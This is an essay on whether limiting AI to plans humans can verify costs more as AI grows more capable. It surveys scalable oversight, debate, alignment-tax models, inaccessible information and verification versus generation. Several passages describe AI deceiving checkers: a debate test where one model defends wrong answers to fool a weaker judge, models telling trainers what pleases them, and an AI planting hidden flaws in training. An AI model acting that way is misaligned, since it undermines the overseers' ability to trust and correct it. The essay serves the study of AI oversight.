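# Does the cost of restricting AI to checkable strategies grow with capability?

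## What does it mean to restrict an AI to checkable strategies, and how is the cost measured?

Restricting an AI system to checkable strategies is one proposed way to keep people in charge of AI systems that may surpass them at science, engineering and planning. The system can search without restriction, but its operators act only on proposals whose merit someone can establish. This protects them from mistaken proposals and from ones the system has designed to mislead them. The restriction has a cost because the best proposal may be one that nobody can check, and checking takes time even when it succeeds. Whether that cost rises, levels off or falls as AI systems become more capable is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how the cost is measured.

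Suppose an AI proposes an unusual design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no engineer can follow. Paul Christiano, then working on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want) at OpenAI, described this situation in a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. A laboratory can approve the design and see how it turns out, or refuse because nobody understands it. If it refuses, it ends up, in Christiano's words, "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

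A strategy is any plan, design, proof, program or course of action that an AI proposes or carries out, such as the accelerator design. The checker is the person, tool, other AI system or combination of these that must accept a strategy before anyone uses it. A strategy is checkable when the checker can reliably judge how good it is, within the time and ability it has, even if the proposer might be trying to mislead it. That last condition makes the standard stricter than ordinary engineering review. Engineers usually assume that the colleague who drew the plans wanted the machine to work, so they check a sample of the calculations and trust the rest. Sampling gives little protection against a misleading proposer who can guess which calculations will be checked.

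### Ways of checking, and who checks

The laboratory could test the result by building the accelerator, or a short section of it, and measuring the beam. Nobody would have to understand the argument. People already rely on some AI systems in this way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any human's. A biologist can still compare a predicted shape with one measured by experiment. But tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try, and a design meant to deceive would pass them and fail later. Some strategies allow no trial run because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, an AI agent's actions may be irreversible.

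Or the laboratory could ask for a proof. The AI states a claim, for example that the beam stays inside the pipe at every permitted magnet setting, and supplies a derivation that a simple program can verify line by line. The engineers then know that the claim is true without knowing why. The proof doesn't cover anything the claim leaves out, such as whether the equations describe the real magnets or whether the finished machine will be useful to the physicists.

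The most demanding check requires engineers to understand the reasons for a design well enough to defend it themselves. This can catch faults that no test or theorem covered, but it also rules out the most strategies. AI agents may be able to plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people cannot read, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), so a developer who insists on readable reasoning may have to give up some capability. The same accelerator can therefore count as checkable at a laboratory that accepts beam measurements but not at one that requires its engineers to follow the argument, and the stricter laboratory gives up more by restricting itself to checkable designs.

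A person who checks alone has roughly fixed abilities, since training and better textbooks improve them only slowly, but a person with AI help might do better every year as AI improves. Researchers use the name scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker checker judge the work of a stronger system. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) ask, "How can we supervise AI systems that exceed human capabilities?" In Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, the human overseer uses several copies of the current AI as assistants while training it further, in the hope that the team always stays smarter than the system it is training. Another proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue over a claim in front of a weaker judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version that extends reliable oversight to computations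 the judge could not feasibly perform itself.

### Two kinds of error

Computer scientists call a checking procedure complete if it accepts good strategies, and sound if it rejects bad ones, including any that the proposer built to fool it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines both terms precisely for a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, Alice can always win by arguing honestly and correctly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by honestly following the rules, whatever Alice does.

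Theorems of this sort assume players who can follow the rules correctly, so the reliability of real checkers has to be measured. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test of soundness in which one language model, Sonnet 4.6, defended deliberately wrong answers to hard science questions, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, had to accept or reject them without knowing about the deception. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 of 198, or 9.1%. A gap of six runs is too small to say whether the added instructions helped. The rates also depend on the checker knowing something about the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model near the limit of its competence may raise spurious objections to good arguments and miss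 the flaws in bad ones.

Every good strategy that the checker rejects adds to the cost of the restriction. Accepting a bad strategy is a separate problem, because the restriction then fails to protect people. A checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound, but it leaves an AI that can do nothing. A laboratory can bring the measured cost close to zero by accepting nearly everything, so a cost figure means little unless we also know how often the checker accepts bad strategies.

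### The cost as a difference and as a fraction

The restriction cost is measured by comparing two systems of equal capability, one that may use any strategy it finds and one that may use only checkable strategies. If the unrestricted system achieves value U and the restricted system achieves value R, the cost is U − R as a difference and (U − R)/U as a fraction. It is one of a wider family of costs called the alignment tax or safety tax. EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a glossary entry, defines this as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, a similar entry, names the ends of the scale No Tax, where aligning a system loses no performance (a fraction of 0), and Max Tax, where it loses all performance (a fraction of 1).

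An unrestricted system can pick a checkable strategy whenever that is the best one, so it never does worse than an otherwise identical restricted system, provided that it chooses well for its users. Real systems do not always choose well, so the cost of the restriction could be negative. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike recalls an early OpenAI comparison in which people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to those of the plain GPT-3 model, even though that version of InstructGPT was more than a hundred times smaller. Leike counts such gains as a negative tax. Checking could similarly offset its own cost by catching mistakes. The small model that follows leaves out this possibility.

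Suppose the unrestricted system achieves value c, and the checker can follow strategies up to value h. The restricted system achieves the smaller of c and h, so the cost, measured as a difference, is zero until c reaches h and c − h after that. For a checker without help, h is fixed, say at 50. Once c passes 50, any further gain in c raises the cost by the same amount, and the fraction of value lost, (c − h)/c, approaches 1 as c grows.

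Suppose the checker now has AI help that improves with the system, so that h = 10 + 0.8c. At c = 50 the limit is also 50, so the cost is zero. At c = 100 the limit is 90 and the cost is 10. At c = 1,000 the limit is 810 and the cost is 190. This difference keeps growing as capability grows. As a fraction of capability, the cost is 0.2 − 10/c, which is 10% at c = 100 and 19% at c = 1,000 and never quite reaches 20%. From c = 100 to c = 1,000, the cost grows nineteenfold when measured as a difference, but when measured as a fraction it has nearly stopped rising by the end of that range.

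Other assumptions about the checker give other patterns. In the table each entry is the difference, with the fraction in brackets.

| What the checker can follow | c = 50 | c = 100 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit: h = 50 | 0 (0%) | 50 (50%) | 950 (95%) |
| Help that keeps up in part: h = 10 + 0.8c | 0 (0%) | 10 (10%) | 190 (19%) |
| Help that stays 10 behind: h = c − 10 | 10 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
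| Help that catches up: h = 1.1c − 30 | 25 (50%) | 20 (20%) | 0 (0%) |

The model is illustrative. The 10 and the 0.8 don't come from experiments, and nobody has a unit of value that fits both a particle accelerator and a business plan. Some valuable strategies are also easy to check, such as a safe's combination, which can take weeks to find but seconds to try. The model leaves these out because it puts value and difficulty of checking on a single scale. The choice between difference and fraction still matters outside the model. A company competing with less careful rivals will mostly care about the fraction, because it measures how far behind them the company is. Someone estimating how many patients went untreated because nobody could check a new drug design will care about the difference.

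### Costs that money can cover and strategies that stay closed

Leike prefers to measure the loss in extra computation. If an unaligned model scores Z on a task and a more aligned one scores only Z′, the tax is how much more computation the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to reach Z. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to reach Z has a tax of 100%.

The table does not show how much more capable a restricted system must be to match an unrestricted one. When h = 10 + 0.8c, a restricted system needs a capability of 1,237.5 to match an unrestricted system at c = 1,000, and it never needs to be more than 25% more capable than the system it is matching. If h stays at 50, the restricted system cannot exceed 50, however capable it becomes.

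A payable cost is one that more money, computing or time can cover. For example, the laboratory hires more engineers, waits another year, and gets its accelerator. A closed-off strategy is one that the restricted system can never use, because no amount of these resources would let the checker establish its merit. Christiano's "permanently" refers to strategies of this kind. How much they matter depends on the alternatives. The laboratory loses very little if a design that engineers can check runs almost as well as the one they can't, but it gets no accelerator if no checkable design works. Which strategies are closed off also depends on the checker, and a checker with better help may be able to evaluate more of them.

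Costs that can be met by spending more can be very high and still bearable if they fall on a small part of the work. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, calculates that making 0.1% of an AI system's actions a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. The calculation assumes that someone knows which actions are dangerous. Gooen concedes that it fails if danger is spread widely across tasks, though he doubts that it will be. Leike makes a similar calculation for research. If AI systems do the alignment work for a new model at 1% of its development cost, a 1,000% tax on that work raises the figure to 11%. A developer could afford that, provided the tax does not rise steeply from one generation of models to the next. Neither calculation applies to a strategy that is closed off entirely, because no amount of spending makes it available.

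Delay needs to be measured separately from lost performance and added expense. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes how well a system performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it is available. A restricted system can fall short on each of these, and which shortfall matters depends on the circumstances. In one of the paper's scenarios, a single AI project improves so fast that it gains control over the future, and a rival with a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs 100 days longer. In another, AI systems take over the world economy gradually, over several decades, so a late start hardly matters and price and performance decide the outcome.

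Checking slows work the most where AI systems are fastest. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that even effective human oversight of AI agents may undermine their main selling point, which is that they work on their own. In research, delays may also accumulate, since each result helps to produce the next.

### Safety tax functions

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, considers how such costs change over the life of a technology. For each level of capability, he asks how much safety the technology needs to avert the danger. He suggests measuring both safety and capability by the dollars or months of researchers' time put into them. Dividing safety by capability then gives a tax rate. At a rate of 10%, people spend ten cents on safety for every dollar they spend on making the technology more powerful.

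Some problems need solving only once. Engineers who have worked out error-correcting codes can keep using them against noisy signals with very little effort, and builders who know about fire-resistant materials can use them in far larger buildings than first intended. For such problems, the amount of safety needed stops rising once somebody finds the solution. Other problems need continuing effort. In computer security, each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them, so defenders have to keep working. Most real cases mix the two, as Cotton-Barratt says of his own examples. Error-correcting codes carry a small ongoing overhead, and individual security holes often have clean fixes.

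Cotton-Barratt expects the tax rate to typically peak and then level off. It starts low because a technology with little power needs little safety work. Once there is nothing important left to discover about making the technology more powerful or safer, the rate stays constant and covers only the routine work of using it safely. In between, developers have to put resources into both routine safety and unfinished research on how to make it less demanding. He also thinks there could be several peaks, or none above the final level if the safety research finished early. For anyone who has to persuade competing developers to accept the tax, he thinks the height of the peak matters most, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and where the rate settles.

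In a sequel, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt places the peak for AI when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. Systems about as smart as people have few ways to cause a catastrophe that would end or permanently cripple humanity. He expects researchers, many of them AIs, to have worked out most of the theory of supervising minds smarter than one's own by the time much stronger systems exist. In the middle period, AI might automate capabilities research well before safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. He is not very confident of this, but says that "it seems better to be wrong than vague".

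Cotton-Barratt's argument depends partly on his view that strongly superintelligent systems are likely to have the kind of philosophical judgement that safety work may require. Will Aldred challenged this in a reply to the post, giving only a 30 or 40% chance that such systems would be philosophically competent unless their developers made a special effort. Cotton-Barratt answered that his argument required only a weaker skill, reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test.

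His curve does not apply directly to the restriction cost. It tracks all spending on safety, whereas the restriction cost is only the value or time lost to checking. It also assumes that some amount of safety spending is enough at each level of capability, so it does not account for closed-off strategies. And he attributes a low long-run rate to developers learning to build minds that think safely by construction and need little oversight. A laboratory that trusted such a mind would let it build the accelerator without following the argument. The safety tax would then fall because the laboratory had lifted the restriction, but the cost of keeping the restriction could be as high as ever.

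As systems become more capable, the restriction cost could grow, level off or fall. It grows if checkers fall further and further behind. In the worst case, the fraction of value lost approaches 100%, as it does for a checker whose abilities never improve. The cost levels off if help keeps the checker within a fixed proportion of the system's ability, although the difference in value may keep widening. It falls if checkers catch up, or if someone finds a general way to make strong strategies checkable that keeps working as systems improve. A rising cost among today's systems would be compatible with all three outcomes, because a cost that eventually levels off or falls may rise first.

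## Why might the best strategies move beyond what people can check?

The small model in the last section assumes that better strategies are harder to check. Christiano has argued for something like this since the 2018 interview in which he gave the particle accelerator example. In that example, a laboratory that refuses every design it can't understand permanently gives up many good options.

How much this hurts depends partly on what other people do. In the same interview, Christiano said competition is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious group could keep its land and resources and take things slowly. But a country ten years ahead in technology can expect to claim more of the resources that nobody owns yet. Even without competition, he thought some problem would remain, perhaps a third as large, because most people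 want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical.

The accelerator example shows how the restriction can have a cost, but it gives no reason to expect that cost to grow as AI improves. To find one, we need to explain where good designs that nobody can follow come from.

### Facts that an AI can use but nobody can check

Christiano later gave such an account, based on what he calls inaccessible information. Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next by scoring its predictions against what she says. The model may do well partly because it represents her thoughts in detail. But nobody can score an answer to "What is Alice thinking?", so the developers can't train the model to answer that question in the same way.

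Christiano defines information as accessible if people can reach it through some combination of checking and transfer, and as inaccessible otherwise. Checking means verifying something directly, using other accessible information. Transfer happens when the simplest model that gives the checkable answers also gives others. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month correctly, although Christiano thinks this kind of transfer is "kind of dicey". As an example of inaccessible information, a customer can read a bank statement but may have no way to find out how much money the account really holds. People can likewise tell whether they find an argument convincing more easily than whether it is correct, which matters a lot if they are deciding whether to approve an AI's plan.

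AI models pick up inaccessible information because it helps them predict things that people do check. Physicists came to believe in electrons in much the same way, because electrons explained the behaviour of objects they could see. Christiano isn't much worried about scientific hypotheses, since they are usually very simple, but he does worry about knowledge that resembles intuition. A programmer may be sure that some code will be hard to maintain but have little evidence to offer except a long record of being right. An AI that chose strategies on such grounds could be right more often than the people checking it, yet be unable to give them reasons they could examine.

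Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. It could report what it knows, or it could work out which answer would most please its trainer. A weak model would often misjudge what pleases people, so training would tend to favour honest reporting. A model that understood people and its own training would do at least as well by pleasing them, and Christiano expects this by the time models reach human level. As models improved, the follow-up questions that expose a weak model's made-up answers would stop working, and a laboratory would have to reject more proposals to stay as well protected as before.

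To show the harm in ignoring inaccessible facts, Christiano imagines a company run entirely on A/B tests, in which it tries two versions of something and keeps the one that scores better on a number it can measure. The company would sacrifice everything it couldn't measure, so its code would become unmaintainable, it would lose its customers' goodwill, its research would stop, and regulators would turn against it. He fears that people who judge plans only by what they can check would lose to AI systems that also consider what people can't check, about as quickly as this company would lose to its competitors.

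A more capable optimiser would probably ruin the company faster, since it would find more ways to improve the measured numbers while causing losses that nobody measures. But the example is extreme, because real managers also use their judgement about code and customers, and checkers in a laboratory would use their judgement too. The example shows that the cost could be very large when a checker sees only a few numbers, but not how large it is when the checker sees more.

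### Strategy-stealing

The A/B-test company illustrates a broader question, which Christiano calls strategy-stealing. For any strategy A that an AI could use to bring about some arbitrary outcome, is there a matching strategy A* that gets people what they want in the long term without leaving them at a disadvantage in the short term? If there always is, people can compete by using AI systems that follow strategies like A*, but they also have to be able to recognise A*. The problem arises when an AI can tell that A leads to a universe full of paperclips (the field's stock example of a worthless goal) but nobody can tell that A* leads to human flourishing.

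Christiano thinks this becomes a safety problem when three conditions hold together:

- People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't judge plans by checkable consequences alone.
- Inaccessible information is a competitive advantage.
- Some AI systems can use it to gain influence, for example because they pursue a long-term goal that happens to be accessible.

He points out that the odds are uneven, because people do well only if one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, is accessible, while any goal that benefits from accumulating influence is enough to create danger.

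The disadvantage of restricting AI to checkable strategies grows with capability only if the competitive advantage of uncheckable strategies does too. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, gives a partial reason to expect this. He observes that human-like scientific understanding, even when automated, may be much less efficient than training opaque models of the world directly. If so, AI systems would end up knowing things that people don't, even while trying to help them. But he doesn't argue that the efficiency gap widens, and a method that is always half as efficient stays behind by a constant fraction.

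The same post also gives reasons to expect that restricting AI to checkable strategies would sacrifice little at first. Christiano thinks it quite possible that AI systems will build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning that people would recognise as science. He also expects their speed and low cost to transform the world well before they need to understand much that people do not. He is more pessimistic about the long run and doubts that AI systems will keep managing without important inaccessible knowledge, though he isn't sure how bad the problem will be or how early it will appear. He calls the argument informal and sees a reasonable chance that somebody will find a solution through one of its gaps.

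### Could developers simply pay for safety?

In a discussion of prizes for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer, Christiano addressed the difference between a penalty developers can accept and a strategy they can't use at all. He wrote that developers who don't mind losing capability can train a model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen, and then improve those predictions with science and debate. But he knew of no easy way to reach superhuman performance merely by accepting a big penalty. He didn't even know of a method whose only fault was needing an enormous amount of computing, and he guessed that finding one would be most of the way to a full solution.

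A reader replied that he would welcome a very inefficient method, even one whose inefficiency grew with capability, as long as it didn't limit what the AI could eventually do. Christiano answered that inefficiency and limits are hard to tell apart. Amplification and debate might scale very far, but they depend on how good the AI assistants and debaters are. He also guessed that a method guaranteed to be at most ten times slower than an unrestricted system would be about as hard to find as one allowed to be far slower. Most realistic kinds of slowdown can get arbitrarily bad in the worst case, whereas the plausible approaches he knew of seemed likely to be roughly competitive.

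If that is right, restricting AI to checkable strategies is more likely to add a modest overhead or prove unworkable than to become steadily more burdensome while remaining practical. However, Christiano was looking for methods that survive every counterexample anyone can construct, and everyday engineering may offer many cases in between.

Another participant suggested replacing some of the connections inside a neural network with messages in ordinary language, and requiring that people can understand them. The loss of capability might be enormous, but the participant thought it could plausibly be much smaller for extremely capable systems than for current ones. Christiano replied that this depends on how developers choose the messages. If people design the reasoning process and understand why it works, the system is safe, but it has about the same limits as amplification and debate. If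 training shapes the messages to get good results, people may be able to read every step without knowing why the whole process works. A laboratory that accepted such a system because its steps were readable would lose less capability, but it would no longer be restricting itself to checkable strategies.

### Is anything powerful enough to matter also checkable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect a catastrophe. As Christiano reads him, he seems to argue that people couldn't verify a pivotal act proposed by an AI. A pivotal act is a single action large enough to end the danger from misaligned AI, such as using overwhelming power to restrict who can have powerful computers. On this view, any plan that people could check would be too weak to end that danger.

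If success requires a pivotal act and no such act can be checked, restricting AI to checkable strategies rules out success from the start, and more capability doesn't help unless the checker improves too. This argument is much weaker if smaller contributions also count, and Christiano thinks they do. Aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up opportunities that a misaligned system might have exploited to grow explosively. A restricted system might therefore do a lot of good even if it could never propose a checkable pivotal act.

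Christiano also thinks that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking, and clearly overconfident. He cites practical experience in research and development, "where verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When readers asked for examples, he began with theoretical computer science, where a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. He also said that confirming that general relativity explains the known observations is far easier than inventing the theory, and that testing a quantum computer is easier than building one. He said software is easier to check than to write, provided that the reviewer can run it, get clear explanations and ask for good tests. He made the same claim about philosophy and futurism, but admitted that the evidence there is less objective.

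Jan Leike makes a similar case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI. He notes that spectators can tell who is winning at a sport they play badly, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Even so, reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept the papers rated highest.

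The 77% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly on rejections. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, and Leike leaves open whether NeurIPS papers advance scientific knowledge. He claims only that it is easier for people to judge whether a paper will get into the conference than to write one that does.

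Even if he and Christiano are right that checking is much easier than producing, the restriction cost may not stay low. If reviewing takes 1.2% of the effort of writing, as in Leike's example, a research programme that would take people 10 million hours to produce would take 120,000 hours to check, or 60 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Several participants in the discussion of Christiano's 2022 post raised versions of this worry. One agreed that verification is much easier than generation but denied that it is generally "easy enough". Another asked whether the examples break down once plans get complicated enough. Unless the difficulty of checking levels off at something people can manage, they will eventually meet a plan they can't verify. That participant thought much depended on the speed of AI progress, because slow progress would leave time to use weaker AI systems to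 produce plans that people could check.

People can also miss mistakes for a long time when nobody is trying to fool them. A participant in the same discussion gave the example of Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. Christiano replied to the worry about deliberate deception with an example from hardware. Someone who tries as hard as possible to make a chip that people will think is useful will usually make a useful one. Making a chip that only seems useful is possible but apparently much harder, and he thought recognising an argument that exposed the fake would be easier than producing the fake.

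Leike is more cautious about deception. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who didn't know about the trick would miss it. If reviewers also can't run suspicious code until they have inspected it, rewriting the code themselves might be easier than finding what is hidden in it. The AI's version would then be almost useless to a laboratory that insisted on checking.

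Leike also doesn't expect the advantage of checking to last forever. His preferred form of scalable oversight, recursive reward modelling, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems. He says that it "won't scale indefinitely" and has to work only until AI can do a large share of alignment research. His argument is a reason to expect a manageable cost up to that point, but it doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

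### Faults that nobody thinks to look for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the optimistic picture even for everyday products. He thinks that if he researched something in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He missed it when he bought the product because he didn't know what to look for, so manufacturers had little reason to fix it.

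In the comments, Wentworth gives the example of a sore neck. His chair, desk and screen are slightly out of position, so he bends his neck without noticing, and it hurts hours later with no obvious cause. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble, because they don't fully understand what they want or what to look for. He still thinks there is a significant chance of delegating most of that research successfully, though he doesn't expect it to work as a rule.

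Even when a product fails, people sometimes can't tell who made the mistake. Wentworth imagines being one of 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. He makes the backup yellow connector. The product launches and fails, and he can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large and costly project in itself. In the same discussion, another commenter listed ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. People sometimes took decades to discover the problem.

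Several readers objected that Wentworth had misstated Christiano's view. They said Christiano claimed that verification is easier than generation, but the post argued against the claim that verification is easy. One critic, who shares Christiano's position, said a refrigerator's hidden faults mattered little unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another said that Christiano certainly doesn't think checking is always easy, since he considers it hard to tell whether a job applicant will be good. Christiano did not reply, and one commenter noted that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government.

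I think the objection succeeds as a reading of Christiano, but it doesn't remove Wentworth's worry about AI.

The critics compare a bought refrigerator with one the buyer would have to build, and by that standard shoppers do very well. Wentworth compares it with the refrigerator he could have had if he had known what to ask for. His comparison is closer to the restriction cost, which is also a loss relative to a better available option.

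Wentworth also answered that a single property people can't verify is enough to cause trouble if their survival depends on it. His candidates include whether an AI is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" extends to new situations the way ours does. He expects hard-to-verify properties to become the main bottleneck, because people can readily delegate whatever is easy to verify. This gives some reason to expect the cost to rise with capability, since the parts of a project that people can't check would make up more of what remains as AI takes over the checkable parts. How much it rises depends on how many projects contain such parts, which we can't learn from a survey of household goods.

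### Which research can people judge?

Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a clear number that should go up, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These judgements are fuzzier, but researchers can test predictions and check mathematics, and their record is fairly good. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, has no experiments or formal methods to settle disputes, so people rely on thinking and arguing, and they often go on disagreeing.

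Alignment research includes all of these. In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment at the easy-to-check end, in which AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure and scored their methods on safety benchmarks. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. The benchmarks made the methods easy to compare, but a good score is only as informative as the benchmark. Deciding which dangers a benchmark should cover, or whether a plan for building a superintelligent system is safe, is closer to conceptual work.

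Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research at the level of top human experts. He suspects that this may be enough to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at that level, and that those systems could then help with the conceptual part. For example, they could run many experiments on scalable oversight to find out which methods catch errors. But he doubts that such methods will always let people evaluate work beyond their own expertise. A large team of average online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even with the work broken into small pieces and AI systems debating the relevant points. Physicists might have the same trouble evaluating superhuman string theory.

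One reader objected that normal science also relies heavily on conceptual thinking. The reader gave the example of looking up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and finding very different numbers. Carlsmith agreed that scientists have to understand what they are trying to measure before they can tell which measurement is better, but said they can keep testing that understanding against experiments. His categories therefore overlap, and a field can be easy to check in one part and hard in another.

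People can also judge work by how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can find out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Rohin Shah, in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, compares AI-driven alignment research at Google DeepMind to hiring people, including people more competent than himself. He accepts that a new hire's work may look good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, and he thinks this risk is more severe with AI. Trust in the process could let a laboratory use work that it can't check directly. But if that trust depends on the AI not trying to mislead anyone, the laboratory has relaxed the restriction, and any fall in the restriction's cost comes partly from accepting more risk.

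In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful than Carlsmith, even about AI systems that aren't sabotaging the research. They argue that many alignment tasks have no clear criteria for success, and that human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed. The resulting research would contain undetected errors, and people could combine it into a safety assessment that is convincing but catastrophically wrong.

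Combining evidence is difficult because the errors may be related. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that research agents share training data and methods, and that the people who supervise them share biases. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly declaring a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%, and someone who checked each study separately might never notice the shared mistake.

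## What does complexity theory say about checking and finding?

Christiano's claim that checking is far easier than producing has a mathematical counterpart in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Some of its theorems describe claims that a weak checker can safely accept from a much stronger proposer. Others give the extra work a proposer must do to make an answer checkable, which is the closest mathematical equivalent to the cost of restricting AI to checkable strategies.

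### A tour of Sweden

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every place once and returns to the start. In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the map could check that length by adding up 24,978 distances, but proving that no shorter tour existed took another fourteen months. By June 2003, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they raised that limit to the length of Helsgaun's tour. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

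Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes. A question is in the class P if a program can always answer it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of at most 855,597 units?" is in NP, because the tour itself is the proof. A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. "Is every tour at least 855,597 units long?" is in coNP, because a single shorter tour proves that the answer is "no". Nobody has found a type of short proof that confirms a "yes" answer to this second question for every map. Every question in P is also in NP and in coNP. Most computer scientists expect all three classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

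Suppose two delivery companies own equally capable AI systems, and one of them drives only tours that its staff have checked. The staff need to know how long a tour is, which a computer can add up in well under a second. They don't need to know whether a shorter one exists, because the rival doesn't know that either. The restricted company can therefore use every tour its AI finds, and the restriction puts it at practically no disadvantage, however capable the two systems become. It would lose time only if it insisted on proof that its tour was the shortest. Had it done so in 2003, it would have waited fourteen months and then driven the same route. From June onwards, it could have hoped to save at most 69 units by waiting, or 0.008% of the length.

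This argument requires that people can compare strategies quickly and that the comparison covers everything they care about. It doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, because that question concerns how hard good tours are to find, and both companies face the same difficulty there. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a similar example about choosing a holiday destination. If a person can reliably tell which of two destinations is better, two competing AI systems are enough to find the best one, because an AI that names any other destination loses to a rival that names a better one.

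The restriction starts to put the company at a disadvantage when a strategy's value is slow to check. Suppose the company wants a tour that a driver can still complete within 900,000 units whichever ten of the 1,000 roads close. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose the ten roads. An AI might find such a tour through reasoning that nobody can follow. The unrestricted company would use it, while the restricted one would have to settle for a tour whose value its staff could check.

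### Asking for another program

Wentworth, who gave the example of the refrigerator with hidden faults, thinks people read too much into P and NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, finding is harder than checking for some of those problems, but this implies nothing about problems outside NP. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts, so checking is harder than finding.

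Christiano replied that a mundane task would have made the same point. He can easily make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, but he needs very precise instruments to tell that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough. If someone brings him such a pile, he doesn't have to measure it, because he can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if someone gives him a program and he can't tell whether it halts, he can "just say 'try again'".

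A checker who accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls will never approve one that runs forever, but will reject most useful software. Also accepting loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start preserves this guarantee and allows much of what engineers write. How much is lost by rejecting a program and asking for another depends on how close the best program that obviously halts comes to the best program of any kind, which the halting theorem doesn't determine.

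Other readers pointed out that the proposer can supply evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, and telling from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is hard, but the person who did the multiplication can hand over the factors. A programmer can also deliver a program with a proof that it halts. If the proof is too hard to follow, the checker can reject both.

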